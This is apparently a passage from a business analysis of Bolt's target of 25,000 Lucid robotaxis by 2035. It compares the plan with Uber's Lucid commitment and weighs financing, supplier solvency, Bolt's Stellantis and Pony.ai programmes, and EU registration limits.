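A company in Bolt's position would normally borrow. Banks and leasing companies readily finance ordinary taxis because they can repossess and sell the car if the operator stops paying. A used robotaxi is worth less to a lender because few companies could operate it, its software licence may not pass to a new owner, and a private buyer may not want a car that has a lidar on the roof and has driven 400,000 km. Until there is a second-hand market, lenders would probably charge more for this risk or ask Bolt to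 put up more of its own money.

An $80,000 car costs about $44 a day over five years, before interest, electricity, insurance and repairs. A taxi that works day and night might earn that in a few trips. But the car costs the same when a software fault or a suspended permit keeps it off the road. In ordinary ride-hailing, Bolt's drivers carry that risk. If Bolt owned 25,000 cars, a week without service would cost it about $7.7 million in depreciation alone.

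### Uber's commitment to Lucid

Uber's agreement with Lucid is firmer than Bolt's. Uber originally planned to deploy 20,000 Lucids in "dozens of markets around the world", according to the announcement reproduced by O'Melveny. In April 2026 it raised the number to at least 35,000.

| | Uber | Bolt |
|---|---|---|
| First announced | July 2025 | September 2026 |
| Number of Lucids | At least 35,000 | At least 25,000 |
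| Reported strength | Commitment | Aim |
| Period | Six years for the original 20,000 | None given |
| Car | Gravity and Midsize | Midsize |
| Driving software | Nuro | Nvidia |
| Investment in Lucid | $300 million paid, $200 million more agreed | None reported |
| Cars on the road by November 2026 | More than 100, in tests | None |

The biggest difference is that Uber has invested in Lucid and Bolt has not. Uber's first $300 million reached Lucid in September 2025, two months after the announcement, as Lucid (2025) reported. In April Uber agreed to add $200 million, while an affiliate of PIF agreed to buy $550 million of preferred stock, according to O'Melveny. Uber's $500 million comes to about $14,000 for each of the 35,000 cars. That money buys shares and isn't a deposit, so Uber would still have to pay for the cars. But if Lucid fails, Uber loses money as well as a supplier, so it has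 a reason to help the programme succeed.

Even with this backing, progress has been slow. Sixteen months after the first announcement, only about 0.3% of the 35,000 cars were in testing. In May 2026 the companies still planned to start commercial service in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year, according to Stocktwits' *Lucid Confirms Real-World Robotaxi Testing With Nuro And Uber* (2026), but the start has since moved to early 2027. A delay of a few months is small for a project like this, but it happened even though Uber started with a car already in production.

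The two plans have a similar average pace: Uber's original 20,000 cars over six years come to about 3,300 a year, and Bolt's 25,000 from 2028 to 2035 would be about 3,100. If Uber takes thousands of Lucids a year by 2029, Bolt's number will look much more realistic, because Lucid will have shown that it can build robotaxis in quantity. Bolt's plan will look doubtful if Uber is still operating a few hundred, well before Bolt itself is due to receive large numbers of cars.

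Uber could also become a direct competitor with almost the same car. Marc Winterhoff, then Lucid's interim chief executive, told a *Financial Times* conference in May that the agreement with Uber and Nuro "is not limited to the U.S." and that certain European countries were high on the list (Ashraf, 2026, *Lucid Eyes Rolling Out Gravity SUVs As Robotaxis On Uber In Europe*). The Gravity robotaxi is to operate only on Uber's platform, so Bolt can't use it while it waits for the Midsize version. If Uber brings Midsize robotaxis to the EU under the same type approval as Bolt's, the two companies would have to share the 1,500 registrations a year.

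### Bolt's work with Stellantis and Pony.ai

Even if Lucid delivers all 25,000 cars, Bolt needs 75,000 vehicles from other sources to reach 100,000. The target for starting production under Bolt's agreement with Stellantis is 2029. That is a year after Napoli's earliest date for autonomous Midsize cars, though the two dates may refer to different stages. Lucid could release a few cars in 2028 and still reach volume production after Stellantis does.

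Stellantis is a much safer choice of manufacturer than Lucid. It builds millions of vehicles a year, including many vans in European factories, and it doesn't need a new loan to reach the end of 2027. A van also suits groups, luggage and wheelchairs. However, Lucid's Midsize car should use less electricity. Lucid also has more reason to adapt its car for Bolt, because an order for 25,000 cars would matter far more to Lucid than to Stellantis.

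Bolt's Luxembourg trial with Pony.ai is further along than the Lucid programme, because the Stellantis van already exists and Pony.ai's software already drives passengers in Zagreb without a human driver. Bolt could well offer its first driverless rides in a van like this, years before a Lucid is ready. The trial would also give Bolt's staff practice in cleaning, charging and dispatching robotaxis, little of which depends on the make of the car.

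These programmes make the 100,000 target more credible and the 25,000 Lucids slightly less certain. If the vans work well, Bolt can order more of them and fewer Lucids, and the published terms would not prevent this. If Lucid runs into trouble, Bolt loses time and some development costs but can still enter the market.

### How realistic the target is

A fleet of 25,000 cars would be modest for a company of Bolt's size, equal to about 0.6% of its drivers and couriers. Spread over the 50 largest cities Bolt serves, it would average 500 cars per city. Bolt already has the app and the customers, so it would not have to build demand from nothing as a new operator would. It can also send robotaxis only on trips that suit them and leave the rest to human drivers.

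Bolt also has plenty of time, with more than nine years between the announcement and the end of 2035 and only a few hundred cars needed before 2031. Every main part of the plan now has a named supplier, which wasn't true in September. PIF has kept Lucid in business so far, and Uber has already turned its aim into a larger commitment.

The first doubts are about Lucid, whose present funding won't last until 2028. Its Midsize car is already late, and the company has never built cars in the numbers it plans for Saudi Arabia. If Lucid went bankrupt, the programme could survive, since a new owner might want the platform and the factory, but the bankruptcy would probably delay Bolt by at least a year. On the illustrative path, that delay would halve the fleet in 2035.

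Bolt's commitment is no firmer. It has signed a memorandum instead of an order, reported no investment in Lucid, and not explained how it would pay for the cars. It can therefore announce a large number and lose very little by missing it. The EU limit is a further problem that neither company can solve alone. Using two separate types of car would raise the total possible by the end of 2035 from 7,500 to 12,100 on the same path, still less than half the target. To reach 25,000 by then, Bolt needs roughly $2 billion, working software, a solvent Lucid, and for the EU to lift the limit by about 2032.

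These conditions are linked. If robotaxis prove safe and profitable in Madrid and Munich, banks will lend more readily, Lucid will find investors, and the EU will come under pressure to raise the limit. A serious accident or a long delay would make all three less likely. A large fleet or a very small one is therefore more likely than if the risks were independent. On the evidence so far, a fleet well short of 25,000 in 2035 looks more likely than a large one.

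It will be hard to tell for several years whether the plan is on track. A fleet of 700 cars at the end of 2030 would match the illustrative path exactly, but it would also be consistent with a programme that had stalled after a few pilot projects. A firm order with a deposit would be better evidence than fleet size, because Lucid and its suppliers need at least a year's notice to build thousands of cars.
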